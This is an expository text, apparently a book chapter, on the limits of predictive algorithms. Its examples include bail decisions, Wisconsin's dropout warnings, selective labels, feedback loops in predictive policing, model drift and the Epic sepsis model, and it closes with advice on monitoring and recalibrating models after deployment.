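Suppose a model is right in 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, and a reviewer reverses 100 of its answers. If he picks them at random, he will fix about 10 errors and spoil about 90 correct answers, leaving 820 right. If he finds errors at three times the rate of chance, he will fix 30 and spoil 70, leaving 860 right, which is still fewer than the model got alone. He improves the results only if more than half of his reversals are right, assuming that a wrong yes and a wrong no are equally harmful.

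The same reviewer would be more useful if he could flag cases without reversing them. A second team that investigated his 100 flagged cases would find 30 of the model's errors, compared with 10 in a random sample of the same size. The organisation could look for a common cause, such as a faulty criminal records database, and repair it. The team needs a reliable way to tell which flags are right, because if it repeats the first reviewer's impressions, it may approve the same mistakes.

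Angelova and colleagues estimate that most of the bail judges did no better than chance when they overrode the algorithm, so having judges in the process gave little assurance that anyone was correcting its errors. A court could instead let judges override the algorithm only because of facts that someone can check, such as a conviction that belongs to another person with the same name. This would prevent some good overrides by the most skilled judges, but many more bad ones by the rest.

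### The dropout warning system in Wisconsin

Schools in Wisconsin had a fairly accurate score, but it is unclear whether the score helped students. From 2012 to 2023, the state's Dropout Early Warning System predicted each middle-school student's chance of finishing high school on time, using more than 40 facts, including test scores, family income and school size. It labelled each student's risk as low, moderate or high, and counsellors used the labels mainly to decide which new ninth-graders needed attention first.

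Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, checked the predictions for about 215,000 students. About 97% of the low-risk students graduated on time, compared with 83% of the moderate-risk students and fewer than 70% of the high-risk students. The AUC was 0.80. However, the system was poorly calibrated because it underestimated students' chances of graduating, especially for white students. In groups with an 80% graduation rate, white students had predicted chances of around 35% and non-white students nearly 60%. A school that helped students in order of their predicted chances, lowest first, would have reached the white students first, even though both groups needed help equally.

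Perdomo and colleagues tested whether the labels helped students by comparing those just on either side of the cutoff between labels, a method called a regression discontinuity design. A student with a predicted chance of graduating just below about 75.5% was labelled high-risk, and a student just above it moderate-risk. These students are alike on average in almost everything except the label, so a jump in graduation rates at the cutoff is probably due to the label and whatever help came with it. Comparing all high-risk students with the rest would not have isolated this effect, because the rest were more likely to graduate anyway.

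The analysis included 1,888 students within about one percentage point of the cutoff, from districts that logged in to the system at least once a year. The high-risk label raised the chance of graduating on time by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 11.6. The estimated effect of labeling students moderate rather than low risk was a gain of 2.2 points, and its interval also included zero.

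This is weak evidence of a benefit, but it doesn't show that the system failed. A gain of 4.8 points would be large, about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that size, Perdomo and colleagues would have needed about four times as many students near the cutoff. Their method also doesn't measure whether the label helped students far below the cutoff, who were most at risk of dropping out. Two randomised trials of similar systems in other schools were no more encouraging. The larger, with 73 schools and about 38,000 students, found slightly less chronic absence after a year but no effect on the other outcomes it measured, including suspensions and low grades.

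If the Wisconsin labels didn't help, it would be hard to find out why. The state advised schools to look at high-risk students first, but *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the state gave no prescriptive guidelines for acting on the scores and didn't systematically record what schools did. Counsellors may have ignored the labels or offered tutoring that didn't work, and a more accurate model would fix neither problem.

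Perdomo and colleagues also asked whether schools needed individual scores. They built one model with every available fact and another with only facts about schools and districts, then looked at the 11% of students each model rated most at risk. Of the students picked by the first model, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% of those picked by the second. If extra help raises any student's chance of graduating by five percentage points, then in a state with 10,000 students, giving it to the 1,100 students in either group would produce 55 more graduates.

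This argument's weak point is its assumption that help works equally well for both groups. If help instead prevented one in eight failures to graduate, it would produce about 54 extra graduates in the group chosen by individual scores, but only 44 in the group chosen by school. Choosing by school also misses struggling students in good schools, but it is simpler and allows for help that individual scores can't direct, such as smaller classes. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools produced 10% of its dropouts, so the state already knew where much of the problem was.

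In October 2023 the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction withdrew the scores from schools, saying it wanted to explore data tools that met the current needs of staff and students.

### The case against predictive optimization

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) make the general case against systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and then make a decision about that person based on the prediction. They call this predictive optimization. They reviewed 387 articles, reports and web pages, found 47 possible examples and studied eight closely. They conclude that such a system is illegitimate by default, and that its developers should have to answer seven objections before anyone uses it.

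Wang and colleagues' central objection is that predicting a problem accurately is not enough to solve it. A student may be likely to leave school because the family is moving to another city, for example, in which case tutoring is pointless however accurate the prediction. Supporters of prediction sometimes cite the decision to carry an umbrella, where a good forecast is enough because the umbrella has no effect on the rain. Wang and colleagues say they found no real policy problem like this.

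The table gives an example of each objection and considers whether it also applies to a person who decides without a model.

| Objection | Example | Does it apply to a person? |
|---|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a helpful action | The student whose family is moving | Yes |
| The recorded outcome isn't the one that matters | Courts record arrests, which miss many crimes | Partly; a judge has the same records but can weigh other aims |
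| The model meets people unlike those in its data | Courts across the US use a tool built on a small Ohio sample | Partly; a judge's experience is limited too, but usually local |
| People's futures are hard to predict | A formula with two facts was about as accurate as COMPAS | Yes, usually more so |
| Errors fall unequally on different groups | COMPAS gave more false alarms for some groups than others | Yes |
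| People can't effectively contest decisions | Dutch authorities wrongly accused 30,000 parents of welfare fraud | Partly; a judge can give reasons, but they may not be the real ones |
| People change their behaviour to suit the score | A proposed kidney transplant score gave patients less reason to protect their kidneys | Partly; applicants rehearse for interviews too |

Wang and colleagues found some evidence for every objection in all eight systems, but its strength varies a lot. For COMPAS, six of the seven objections rest on concrete evidence about COMPAS itself. For Velogica, a life insurance score, all seven rest on partial or circumstantial evidence. Wang and colleagues attribute such gaps partly to developers' secrecy. That secrecy is a good reason to demand more information from a developer, but it doesn't show that the product is bad.

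One reply is that human judgment must face the same test. Recht quotes Bradford Hill's point that a doctor without a model also predicts from past cases, and may have seen only two or three. Wang and colleagues themselves describe human judgment as noisy, costly and biased, and accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative is worse. If the mid-Atlantic city dropped its algorithm because of these objections, its defendants would face judges who seem to predict worse and whose errors are harder to study.

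This reply shows that removing a model doesn't by itself make a decision fair, but it doesn't show that anyone should use the model. The choice is rarely just between a model and an expert. Wang and colleagues suggest simple published rules, a lottery among applicants who meet a minimum standard, or changing the institution so that fewer people have to compete for a scarce benefit. These alternatives should face the same test, which should compare what happens to people under each policy, including the help or punishment that follows.

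In the bail study, judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released committed misconduct, or about 13 of every 100 defendants. Angelova and colleagues estimate that releasing everyone would have raised that to about 15. By that estimate, the city was jailing 17 of every 100 defendants to prevent one or two cases of misconduct. With a better algorithm, the city could prevent more misconduct while jailing the same number of people, but it would still have to decide how many to jail.

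## Errors that are never recorded

Angelova and colleagues had to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved, because nobody could observe it. A defendant in jail can't skip a court date, just as an applicant who never got a loan can't default on it. In *The Selective Labels Problem*, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) describe this problem as one in which the "labels", or recorded outcomes, that a model learns from are themselves a result of earlier human decisions.

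The missing outcomes make mistaken refusals much harder to detect than mistaken acceptances. A lender notices that it accepted a bad borrower when it loses money, but refusing a good borrower leaves no loss to enter in its accounts.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan, and the lender accepts 600 of them.

| | Repay, or would have | Default, or would have | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 570 | 30 | 600 |
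| Refused | 300 | 100 | 400 |

The lender's records contain 600 outcomes and 30 mistakes, an error rate of 5%. The lender also refused 300 good borrowers, but its records don't show those mistakes. Counting them, it made 330 mistakes in 1,000 decisions, an error rate of 33%.

An error rate of 33% doesn't prove that the lender should have accepted more people. If a repaid loan earns $100 and a default costs $1,000, lending to all 400 refused applicants would have earned $30,000 and lost $100,000. But suppose 200 of the 400 belonged to a recognisable group in which only 10 people would have defaulted. Lending to that group would have made a $9,000 profit, and 190 people who could repay would have received loans. The lender can't tell from its records whether such a group exists.

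### Why refitting doesn't help

Only the 600 accepted applicants have outcomes, so refitting the score on the latest cases would not show how the refused applicants would have done.

| Refused applicants who would have repaid | Error rate in the records | Full error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 400 | 5% | 3% |
| 300 of 400 | 5% | 33% |
| 380 of 400 | 5% | 41% |

The refitted score would therefore also be the same in all three situations. Testing it on accepted applicants held back from the fitting wouldn't help, because they come from the same 600. The score would forecast defaults of about 5% and the lender would observe about 5%, so the score would seem well calibrated.

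Refitting can also introduce new errors. Suppose a lender used the old score to refuse nearly everyone who had moved house in the past two years, but loan officers made exceptions for 20 recent movers with large savings and didn't record the savings. If one of the 20 defaults, the refitted score will give recent movers a 5% risk of default, and the lender will start accepting all of them, including those with no savings. But the 5% is an estimate of the risk among recent movers whom an officer chose to accept, which is different from the risk among recent movers in general.

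Statisticians can correct for an unrepresentative sample, usually by giving more weight to the kinds of people who are under-represented. The 2018 paper *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* warns that such corrections often fail here, even in the simplest case it considers, where the records include everything the decision-maker knew. For example, if the lender accepted no recent movers, the sample contains none to weight more heavily.

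Another approach is to fill in the missing outcomes by assumption. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (Steging and Zbiegień, 2026) tested five ways of doing this on 90,732 Pennsylvania court cases. Only 0.01% of the defendants who were denied bail missed court, usually because they had escaped or died. A model trained on those records without correction would predict that the defendants judges considered most likely to flee would almost always appear in court.

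| Treatment of detained defendants | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Keep the recorded outcome | They would have come to court anyway |
| Count every detention as a missed court date | None of them would have come |
| Leave them out | They are a random sample of all defendants |
| Leave them out, and give more weight to released defendants who resemble them | The data include everything that influenced the bail decision |
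| Copy the outcomes of the most similar released defendants | Defendants with similar files behave alike |

Steging and Zbiegień used each treatment with three types of model. The choice of treatment changed the models' predictions, sometimes more than the choice of model did. Yet all 15 combinations had nearly the same accuracy on defendants whose outcomes were known, with correlations of 0.10 to 0.11. A court that relied on this test would have had almost no basis for choosing between a model built on the assumption that every detained defendant would have come to court and one built on the assumption that none would.

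### What lenient judges' records reveal

Lakkaraju and colleagues developed a method, called contraction, to recover some of the missing outcomes when several people make the same kind of decision. It relies on some judges being more lenient than others.

Suppose a court assigns cases to judges almost at random, as the city in Angelova and colleagues' study did. Out of 100 defendants each, a lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 fail by missing court or committing a crime, and a strict judge releases 70, of whom 12 fail. To test an algorithm at the strict judge's release rate, researchers rank the lenient judge's 90 releases by predicted risk and cross off the 20 riskiest. They know how all 90 behaved, so they can count the failures among the remaining 70. If there are 9, the algorithm has done better than the strict judge, who had 12.

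The strict judge jailed 20 more people than the lenient judge, which avoided about 6 failures. Jailing 20 of the people the lenient judge released would have avoided about 4 failures if they were chosen at random, and 9 if the algorithm chose them. The comparison works even if both judges noticed things that aren't in the files, because it uses only outcomes that occurred.

However, the 9 failures reflect the decisions of both the lenient judge and the algorithm. The lenient judge had already jailed 10 people, perhaps for good reasons that the algorithm would have missed. Contraction also can't test a policy more lenient than the most lenient judge's. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) calls contraction a heuristic and cautiously describes the result as evidence that algorithms can outperform some judges.

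Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, applied this kind of reasoning to bail decisions in New York City. They estimated that an algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% while jailing as many people as the judges did, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime.

These estimates depend partly on what the judges knew. An algorithm that made every release decision itself would release some people whom judges had jailed, and researchers have to estimate how those people would have behaved from the behaviour of similar people whom judges released. If judges jailed them because of something that came up in court, the jailed people may have been riskier than their files suggested, and the estimated gains would be too large.

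The lenient judges' records provide a partial check. Suppose strict judges release 60 out of 100 defendants with identical files, and 12 of them (20%) fail. Lenient judges release 90 out of 100 such defendants. If 27 fail, the additional 30 releases led to 15 more failures, a rate of 50%, so the strict judges were detecting risk that the files didn't show. If only 18 fail, the additional 30 were no riskier than the rest, and whatever else the strict judges relied on didn't help them identify risk. In both cases, we still don't know how many of the 10 defendants whom even the lenient judges jailed would have failed.

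The estimates also depend on what judges value. A judge who tolerates missed court dates to prevent violence might look careless on a measure that counts both equally. Kleinberg and colleagues checked for this and found that the algorithm could reduce every category of crime, including violent crime, while also reducing racial disparities. That answers the most obvious objections, but crime rates don't measure the value judges may place on mercy.

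A lender that applies one automated score to everybody can't use this method, because it has no lenient loan officers. A court that replaced its judges with the New York algorithm would have the same problem. The city could estimate the algorithm's benefits only because its judges disagreed, and if every decision followed the algorithm, new records would contain no such disagreements. To check the algorithm, the court would have to vary some decisions deliberately, for example by releasing a few people at random.

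### When the decision determines where anyone looks

A lender knows which applicants it refused, but police have no list of the crimes that nobody noticed. They also notice more crime in the places they patrol. If a model uses their records to decide where they patrol next, its predictions influence which crimes are recorded and added to its data.

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, studied this using drug crime in Oakland, California. They chose drugs because health surveys ask people about drug use whether or not the police have caught them. They combined a national survey with a simulated population that matched the city's demographics to estimate where Oakland's drug users lived. The estimated rate of use was fairly even across the city, but two mostly non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

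They then ran an algorithm published by PredPol, one of the largest American sellers of predictive policing software, on the city's records. The algorithm was based on models of earthquakes, in which one event makes others nearby more likely for a while. It used only the type, place and time of past crimes. For each day of 2011, it flagged the areas where it predicted the most drug crime. Extra patrols in those areas would have affected Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was about the same in both groups.

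Critics objected that people don't always use drugs at home, so a map of where users live may not show where drug crime happens. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the human rights research group HRDAG, Lum replied that most drug use happens indoors and that about 65% of the recorded incidents involved possession, not dealing. This is only a partial answer, since police are more likely to find drugs that people carry or sell in the street. Still, it would take an extraordinary amount of travel by drug users to explain a 200-fold difference.

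So far the patrols in the simulation had no effect on the crime records. Lum and Isaac next assumed that police would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to its data. The algorithm's predictions for the targeted areas rose further above its predictions for everywhere else. This result doesn't depend on the map of drug users, but it does depend on the assumed 20% increase. That assumption also limits the distortion, because even an area targeted every day would record only 20% more crime than before.

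### The urn model

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, showed that the distortion has no such limit if police records come only from patrols. They imagined a department with one officer, two districts, A and B, and an urn that holds one ball for each recorded crime, red for A and black for B. Each day the department draws a ball at random, sends the officer to the matching district and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the department adds another ball of the same colour.

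Suppose a patrol finds a crime 60% of the time in A and 40% of the time in B. Ensign and colleagues assume the goal is to patrol in proportion to crime, so A should get 60% of patrols. The urn starts with 50 balls of each colour, and the table gives the average results for rounds of 100 patrols. The mix of colours in the urn at the start of each round determines how that round's patrols are divided.

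| Round | Patrols in A | Patrols in B | Crimes found in A | Crimes found in B | A's share of all balls afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 30 | 20 | 53% |
| 2 | 53 | 47 | 32 | 19 | 56% |
| 3 | 56 | 44 | 33 | 18 | 58% |
| 4 | 58 | 42 | 35 | 17 | 59% |
| 5 | 59 | 41 | 36 | 16 | 61% |

A's share rises toward the correct 60% in the first few rounds, which looks like learning. It passes 60% in the fifth round and keeps rising, because A's recorded crime reflects both its higher crime rate and its additional patrols. Ensign and colleagues proved that the share eventually reaches 100%. Even if the rates are 10% and 11%, every patrol ends up in the district with 11%. If the two districts have equal crime, a district that starts with 60% of the balls will, on average, keep 60% of the patrols forever.

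Reaching the extreme can take a very long time. In the example in the table, A reaches 80% after about 70 rounds and 90% after about 700. With rates of 10% and 11% and 50 balls of each colour, the leading district would typically need more than a trillion recorded crimes to reach 90%. The proof shows that nothing in the loop stops it at the right answer, but it doesn't show that a city would get anywhere near the extreme.

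Discarding old records, as real systems do, speeds the process up considerably. Ensign and colleagues simulated this by giving each ball in the urn a 1% chance of disappearing every day. They used the two Oakland areas with the most recorded drug crime, which started with 609 and 379 balls. Estimated drug use would have justified sending 56.7% of patrols to the first area, but in simulations of 1,000 days, its share converged to 100%.

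Reports from residents slow the loop, because people can call the police from a district that has no patrols. If reports and patrol discoveries count equally in the table's example, and residents report crime at the true rates, A's share settles at about 65%, which is still wrong but much closer to the true 60% than to 100%. Runaway feedback is therefore a much greater danger for drug possession, which police mostly discover themselves, than for burglary, which victims usually report. Lum and Isaac add that willingness to call the police also varies between neighbourhoods, so the reports may be skewed too.

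To fix this, Ensign and colleagues propose discarding a larger share of the crimes that officers discover in heavily patrolled places. Suppose district A gets 900 patrols and district B gets 100, and each patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime. Officers find 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. If the department ignores 90% of the discoveries in A and 10% of those in B, 9 remain from each, which matches the equal crime rates. The department keeps all of the residents' reports, because they don't depend on where officers went.

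In the simulations, this worked well for the urn. With PredPol's own algorithm, the predictions kept fluctuating around the correct rates. The fix needs no access to the software's internal workings, but the department must record which crimes its officers discovered and which residents reported. It also relies on officers finding crime at the true rate wherever they go. If they search more people per patrol in A than in B, the corrected records will still exaggerate crime in A. If B gets no patrols, officers will make no discoveries there for the fix to keep.

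### Evidence from systems in use

Evidence from real deployments is limited, partly because vendors have not published their data (The Markup, 2021). The Markup, a news organisation, analysed predictions that PredPol had made for police departments and found that they fell more heavily on neighbourhoods with more Black and Latino residents. This confirms that the pattern in Lum and Isaac's simulation also occurred in practice. The Markup had no independent measure of crime in those neighbourhoods, so it could not establish how far the predictions were wrong.

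PredPol's founders reported a randomised trial in Los Angeles. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler found no significant difference in the racial make-up of arrests between patrols directed by the algorithm and patrols directed by human analysts. This is good evidence that switching to the algorithm didn't quickly make arrests more skewed, but weak evidence that either method sent officers to the right places, because the analysts also worked from police records.

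*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), which used real crime data from Baltimore, suggests that the loop is less regular than in the urn model. In the simulation, bias could subside for a time and then grow again as the pattern of crime changed. Predictive policing was fairer and more accurate than conventional hot-spot policing in the short term, but its bias grew faster, and in some cases it over-policed white neighbourhoods. A department that judged its system after a few good months could therefore be badly misled.

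The same gap affects systems that pick out individuals. *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026) describes a US Border Patrol program that scans licence-plate records for "suspicious" driving patterns and flags cars for officers to stop. The agency can count how often flagged cars contain something illegal. But unless officers also stop some unflagged cars, it can't tell whether that rate is higher than for other cars, or how many smugglers the system fails to flag.

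### The same gap in experts' experience

Human experts have the same problems. A loan officer who made the 1,000 decisions in the lending example from memory and instinct would also see 30 defaults among 600 loans, and could believe for the rest of his career that he was right 95% of the time. Lum and Isaac point out that police analysts were sending patrols to places with many recorded crimes long before software did. Experts can also affect their own test results by acting on their predictions. Grogger, Jordan and Kirchmaier (2026) adjusted for this in *Explaining the Predictive Performance of Police in Cases of Domestic Abuse*, a study of officers in England and Wales who had to predict serious repeat abuse. Even after this adjustment, the officers predicted poorly, and in some cases worse than chance.

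Missing outcomes also weaken some of the evidence against experts. The Pennsylvania parole interviewers' ratings barely predicted outcomes among the prisoners released on their recommendation, but the test left out the prisoners who had worried them most, because those prisoners were refused parole. If a quarter of the roughly 630 released prisoners failed, the correlation between being refused parole and failing depends entirely on how many of the 114 refused prisoners would have failed if released.

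| Refused prisoners who would have failed | Correlation between refusal and failure |
|---|---|
| None | −0.22 |
| A quarter | 0 |
| Half | 0.20 |
| All | 0.56 |

The extremes are unlikely. Interviewers whose ratings were useless for the men they approved probably weren't exceptionally good at identifying the men to refuse. But if half of the refused prisoners would have failed, which is plausible, the interviewers' recommendations contained useful information that the follow-up couldn't detect. The formula's correlation of 0.22 has the same limitation, since it comes only from released prisoners. A board that used the formula to choose which of the 114 to release would be applying it to a kind of prisoner on whom nobody had tested it.

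## Models that go out of date

A lender that knew how every refused applicant would have behaved could build a better score, but that score might still be wrong next year. One reason is distribution shift, a difference between the cases or relationships a model was built on and those present when it is used. A model can cause such a shift by changing how people act, but shifts also have causes unrelated to the model, such as pandemics, new treatments and new laboratory equipment.

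### Four kinds of change

The mix of patients in hospitals changed suddenly when COVID-19 arrived. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model, a score that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Three weeks before the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases, 9% of patients set off an alert each day. Three weeks after, 21% did, and the total number of alerts had risen by 43% even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported that they were getting too many.

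The study didn't measure whether the alerts had become less accurate. A change in the mix of patients doesn't necessarily make them less accurate on its own, because a forecast that was right for one kind of patient is still right if that kind has the same risk as before.

In the strict sense, a base rate changes when the proportion of people with the outcome changes, but the characteristics of people with and without it stay the same. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* (2026) gives an example from two Chinese cities. The model predicted which children with Kawasaki disease would have serious damage to the heart's arteries. This damage occurred in 2.4% of the patients from Suzhou and 9.7% of those from Fuzhou. The researchers attributed the model's poor calibration to this difference and corrected the calibration by adjusting the overall level of predicted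 risk.

The link between facts and outcome changes when people with the same facts become more or less likely to have the outcome. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) gives the example of new clinical guidelines, which can change the diagnosis doctors make from the same test results.

Sometimes only the way a fact is recorded changes. Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health provider, used a model with 48 facts to decide which chronic patients nurses should follow up first. According to *A global log for medical AI* (2025), Clalit's monitoring system detected a shift in the values of one blood test, lactate dehydrogenase, in mid-2023. Clalit then reran the model with and without a correction to those values, which suggests that the measurement had changed rather than the patients. Converting the new values to the old scale would fix such a problem more directly than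 retraining the model.

### Repairing a changed base rate

Suppose the share of parolees who fail falls from 20% to 10%, and nothing else changes. The parole board can correct its forecasts using odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The odds of failure were 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and are now 0.1/0.9 = 0.111, which is 0.444 times the old odds, so the board should multiply the odds in every forecast by 0.444.

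| Old forecast | Old odds | Odds × 0.444 | Repaired forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.111 | 0.049 | 5% |
| 50% | 1 | 0.444 | 31% |
| 90% | 9 | 4 | 80% |

An example with 2,000 parolees confirms the middle row. At the old rate, 400 fail and 1,600 succeed. If half of those who fail and an eighth of those who succeed have a certain kind of file, that makes 200 men from each group, so the risk for men with that file is 50%. At the new rate, 200 fail and 1,800 succeed. The same kind of file then belongs to 100 who fail and 225 who succeed, so the risk is 100 out of 325, or 31%. Halving every forecast would have given 25% for these men, and 45% for the men whose true risk is now 80%.

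The repair needs only the new base rate. It keeps everyone in the same order of risk, so it can't change the AUC. But it is correct only if the base rate fell for certain reasons. It would be wrong if, for example, a new treatment for addiction had removed the extra risk among men who used heroin.

| Group | Parolees | Failed before | Fail now | Repaired forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past heroin use | 500 | 250 (50%) | 50 (10%) | 31% |
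| No heroin use | 1,500 | 150 (10%) | 150 (10%) | 5% |
| All | 2,000 | 400 (20%) | 200 (10%) | 11% |

The base rate has again fallen from 20% to 10%, and the repaired forecasts add up to about the right total. But the forecasts are three times the true risk for heroin users and half the true risk for the other group. No other multiplier would work either, because the score still ranks heroin users as riskier even though the two groups now have the same risk. The board has to re-estimate the effect of heroin use.

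The rate could also have fallen to 10% because the board stopped releasing men who had used heroin. The other men would still fail 10% of the time, so the original forecasts would be right and correcting them would make them wrong. The same fall in the base rate can therefore call for a multiplier, a new formula or no change.

Comparing the files helps to tell these cases apart. In the treatment example, the board sees 500 heroin users before and after. If people with each kind of file still failed at the old rate, the same mix of files would produce the same number of failures. So if the failure rate halves while the mix stays the same, either the link between the files and failure has changed or failures are being recorded differently.

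### How often models degrade

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, tested four common types of model on 32 datasets about hospital waits, flight delays, the weather and share prices. For each of the 128 combinations, they simulated 20,000 deployments, each time training the model on one year of data ending on a random date and comparing its error at that point with its error days, months or years later. They chose datasets without sudden breaks and models that predicted well at the start. Even so, the models got worse with age in 91% of the combinations.

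That figure includes slow, mild decline as well as sudden failure. Of the 32 datasets, 15 cover American airports and 11 cover the shares of large American companies, so their variety is limited. All the tasks involved predicting a quantity, such as the length of a delay, rather than whether a patient or parolee would have some outcome.

On the same data, a neural network began to fail after a year of accurate predictions, while a simpler linear model stayed accurate. Some models kept their typical error low while their errors became more erratic, which a monthly average would hide. Others stayed accurate for years although their data drifted considerably, so Vela and colleagues conclude that data drift alone isn't enough to determine when to retrain.

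*Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* (2022) describes a sepsis model built on intensive care patients from 2008 to 2010 and applied to patients from 2017 to 2019. Among 100 new patients, of whom about 11 would develop sepsis, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms because of its age. This is a real but modest loss for a model that had gone unchanged for most of a decade.

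An outdated model often still ranks patients well after its predicted risks have stopped matching the observed rates. Guan and colleagues cite a study of seven models for acute kidney injury, which ranked patients about equally well throughout nine years while their predicted risks drifted away from the observed rates. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a Polish registry of intensive care patients from 2010 to 2020. After adjustment for other factors, 15 of 37 factors had a significantly different association with death in the later years than in the earlier ones. Yet a model built on the earlier patients still ranked the later ones well, and its main error was predicting too many deaths overall. The changes in the individual associations had partly cancelled out, so lowering the overall level of predicted risk would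 have corrected most of the error.

A model's predicted risks can also be wrong when its inputs show no significant change. *Prediction of moderate-to-severe postoperative thirst in general anesthesia patients* (2026) tested a model on 152 later patients. Neither the model's six inputs nor the rate of severe thirst had changed significantly, and the model distinguished well between patients with and without severe thirst (AUC 0.88). But its predicted risks were too high on average and much too extreme. With so few patients, the study could have missed a sizable change in the inputs. Overfitting also makes predictions too extreme, so the model may have had this fault when it was new.

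### The Epic sepsis model

The Epic Sepsis Model is often cited as a warning about what happens to models after deployment. Epic Systems, whose software is used by more than half of American hospitals, released it in 2018. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis, and found an AUC of 0.63. The model raised alerts in 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 (67%) of the sepsis cases. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had failed to give antibiotics in time, the group for whom an alert would have been most useful.

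About 12% of the patients who set off an alert had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess eight patients to find one case. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributes the gap to Epic's definition of sepsis, which relied on billing codes and dated the start of sepsis from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that definition by flagging patients doctors have already begun to treat. When the Michigan team removed these late warnings, the AUC fell to 0.63.

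So the case is poor evidence about how models age. The problem was that the model had learned to predict the wrong thing from the start, not that conditions had since changed. A hospital that used Epic's definition and only compared each year's performance with the previous year's might never have noticed.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on the same 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The new version had a higher AUC at every site, ranging from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. However, to catch 60% of cases, one site needed an alert threshold of 14 on a scale of 0 to 100, and another needed 37. A hospital that copied its threshold from elsewhere could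 miss many more cases than it expected. Even with the new version, staff would face 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within 12 hours.

Even the better AUC depends on whether researchers evaluate the model by patient or by prediction. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the second version, without local adjustment, at three hospitals near Boston. The AUC was 0.86 when they used only each patient's highest score, but 0.62 when they assessed the scores hour by hour, as staff would see them, with 24 false alerts for every true one. The four health systems got 0.75 to 0.85 on a similar measure, so local adjustment may help a lot, though the two studies differ in other ways.

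The second version was a real correction, but it reached patients slowly. By August 2025, three years after its release, 95 organisations were using it and more than 100 were still using the first version.

### Testing inputs and outcomes

In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) recommend separate tests for whether the data have changed and whether the model has become worse.

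A test on a model's inputs can start at once because it doesn't need outcomes. A common one, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, compares the shares of two groups that fall below each level of an input and measures the largest gap. If 40% of last year's patients had a blood test result below some level and 55% of this year's do, the gap at that level is 0.15. With 150 patients in each year, a largest gap of that size isn't quite statistically significant. With 100,000 in each, a largest gap of 0.01 is significant, even though it may not affect anyone's care. An input alarm is a reason to check the model, as Clalit did, but not a reason to replace it. No input test would catch the change in the heroin example, because the files stayed the same.

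Tests on performance measure what matters, but they have to wait for outcomes. They should also be designed to detect a drop large enough to matter, and someone has to define that size in advance. Small numbers make such a drop hard to detect. A board that releases 630 prisoners a year has about 52 new parolees a month. If 25% of them usually fail, chance alone can push a month's figure as low as 13% or as high as 37%. To detect a rise to 30%, the board would need to pool many months of releases and wait a year to see how each man did.

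Testing a model repeatedly raises the chance of a false alarm. *A grouped calibration test for logistic regression* (2026) reports simulations in which a monitor tested a well-calibrated model ten times, each time accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm was 21%. Allowing only 0.5% per test reduced it to 3%. The monitor pooled all the data since deployment, so years of good forecasts can hide a recent decline. To follow drift, users have to test each month's or quarter's data separately, which leaves fewer cases per test.

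Many organisations do less than this. Dolin and colleagues cite a review which found that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment. According to *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (2026), about 58% of American hospitals monitored models in use to some extent in 2024, but most of those did not check continuously for drift.

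### Recalibrating or retraining

When a test finds a problem with a model, the simplest repair that fixes it is usually the best. *Learning from drops* (2026), a review of models for cancer blood tests, sets out the usual order. If the model ranks people well but its risk estimates are all too high or too low, its users can shift the overall level. If the estimates are also too extreme or too close to the average, they can narrow or widen the spread as well. They need to re-estimate the weights, which takes more data, only if the relationships between the predictors and the outcome have changed.

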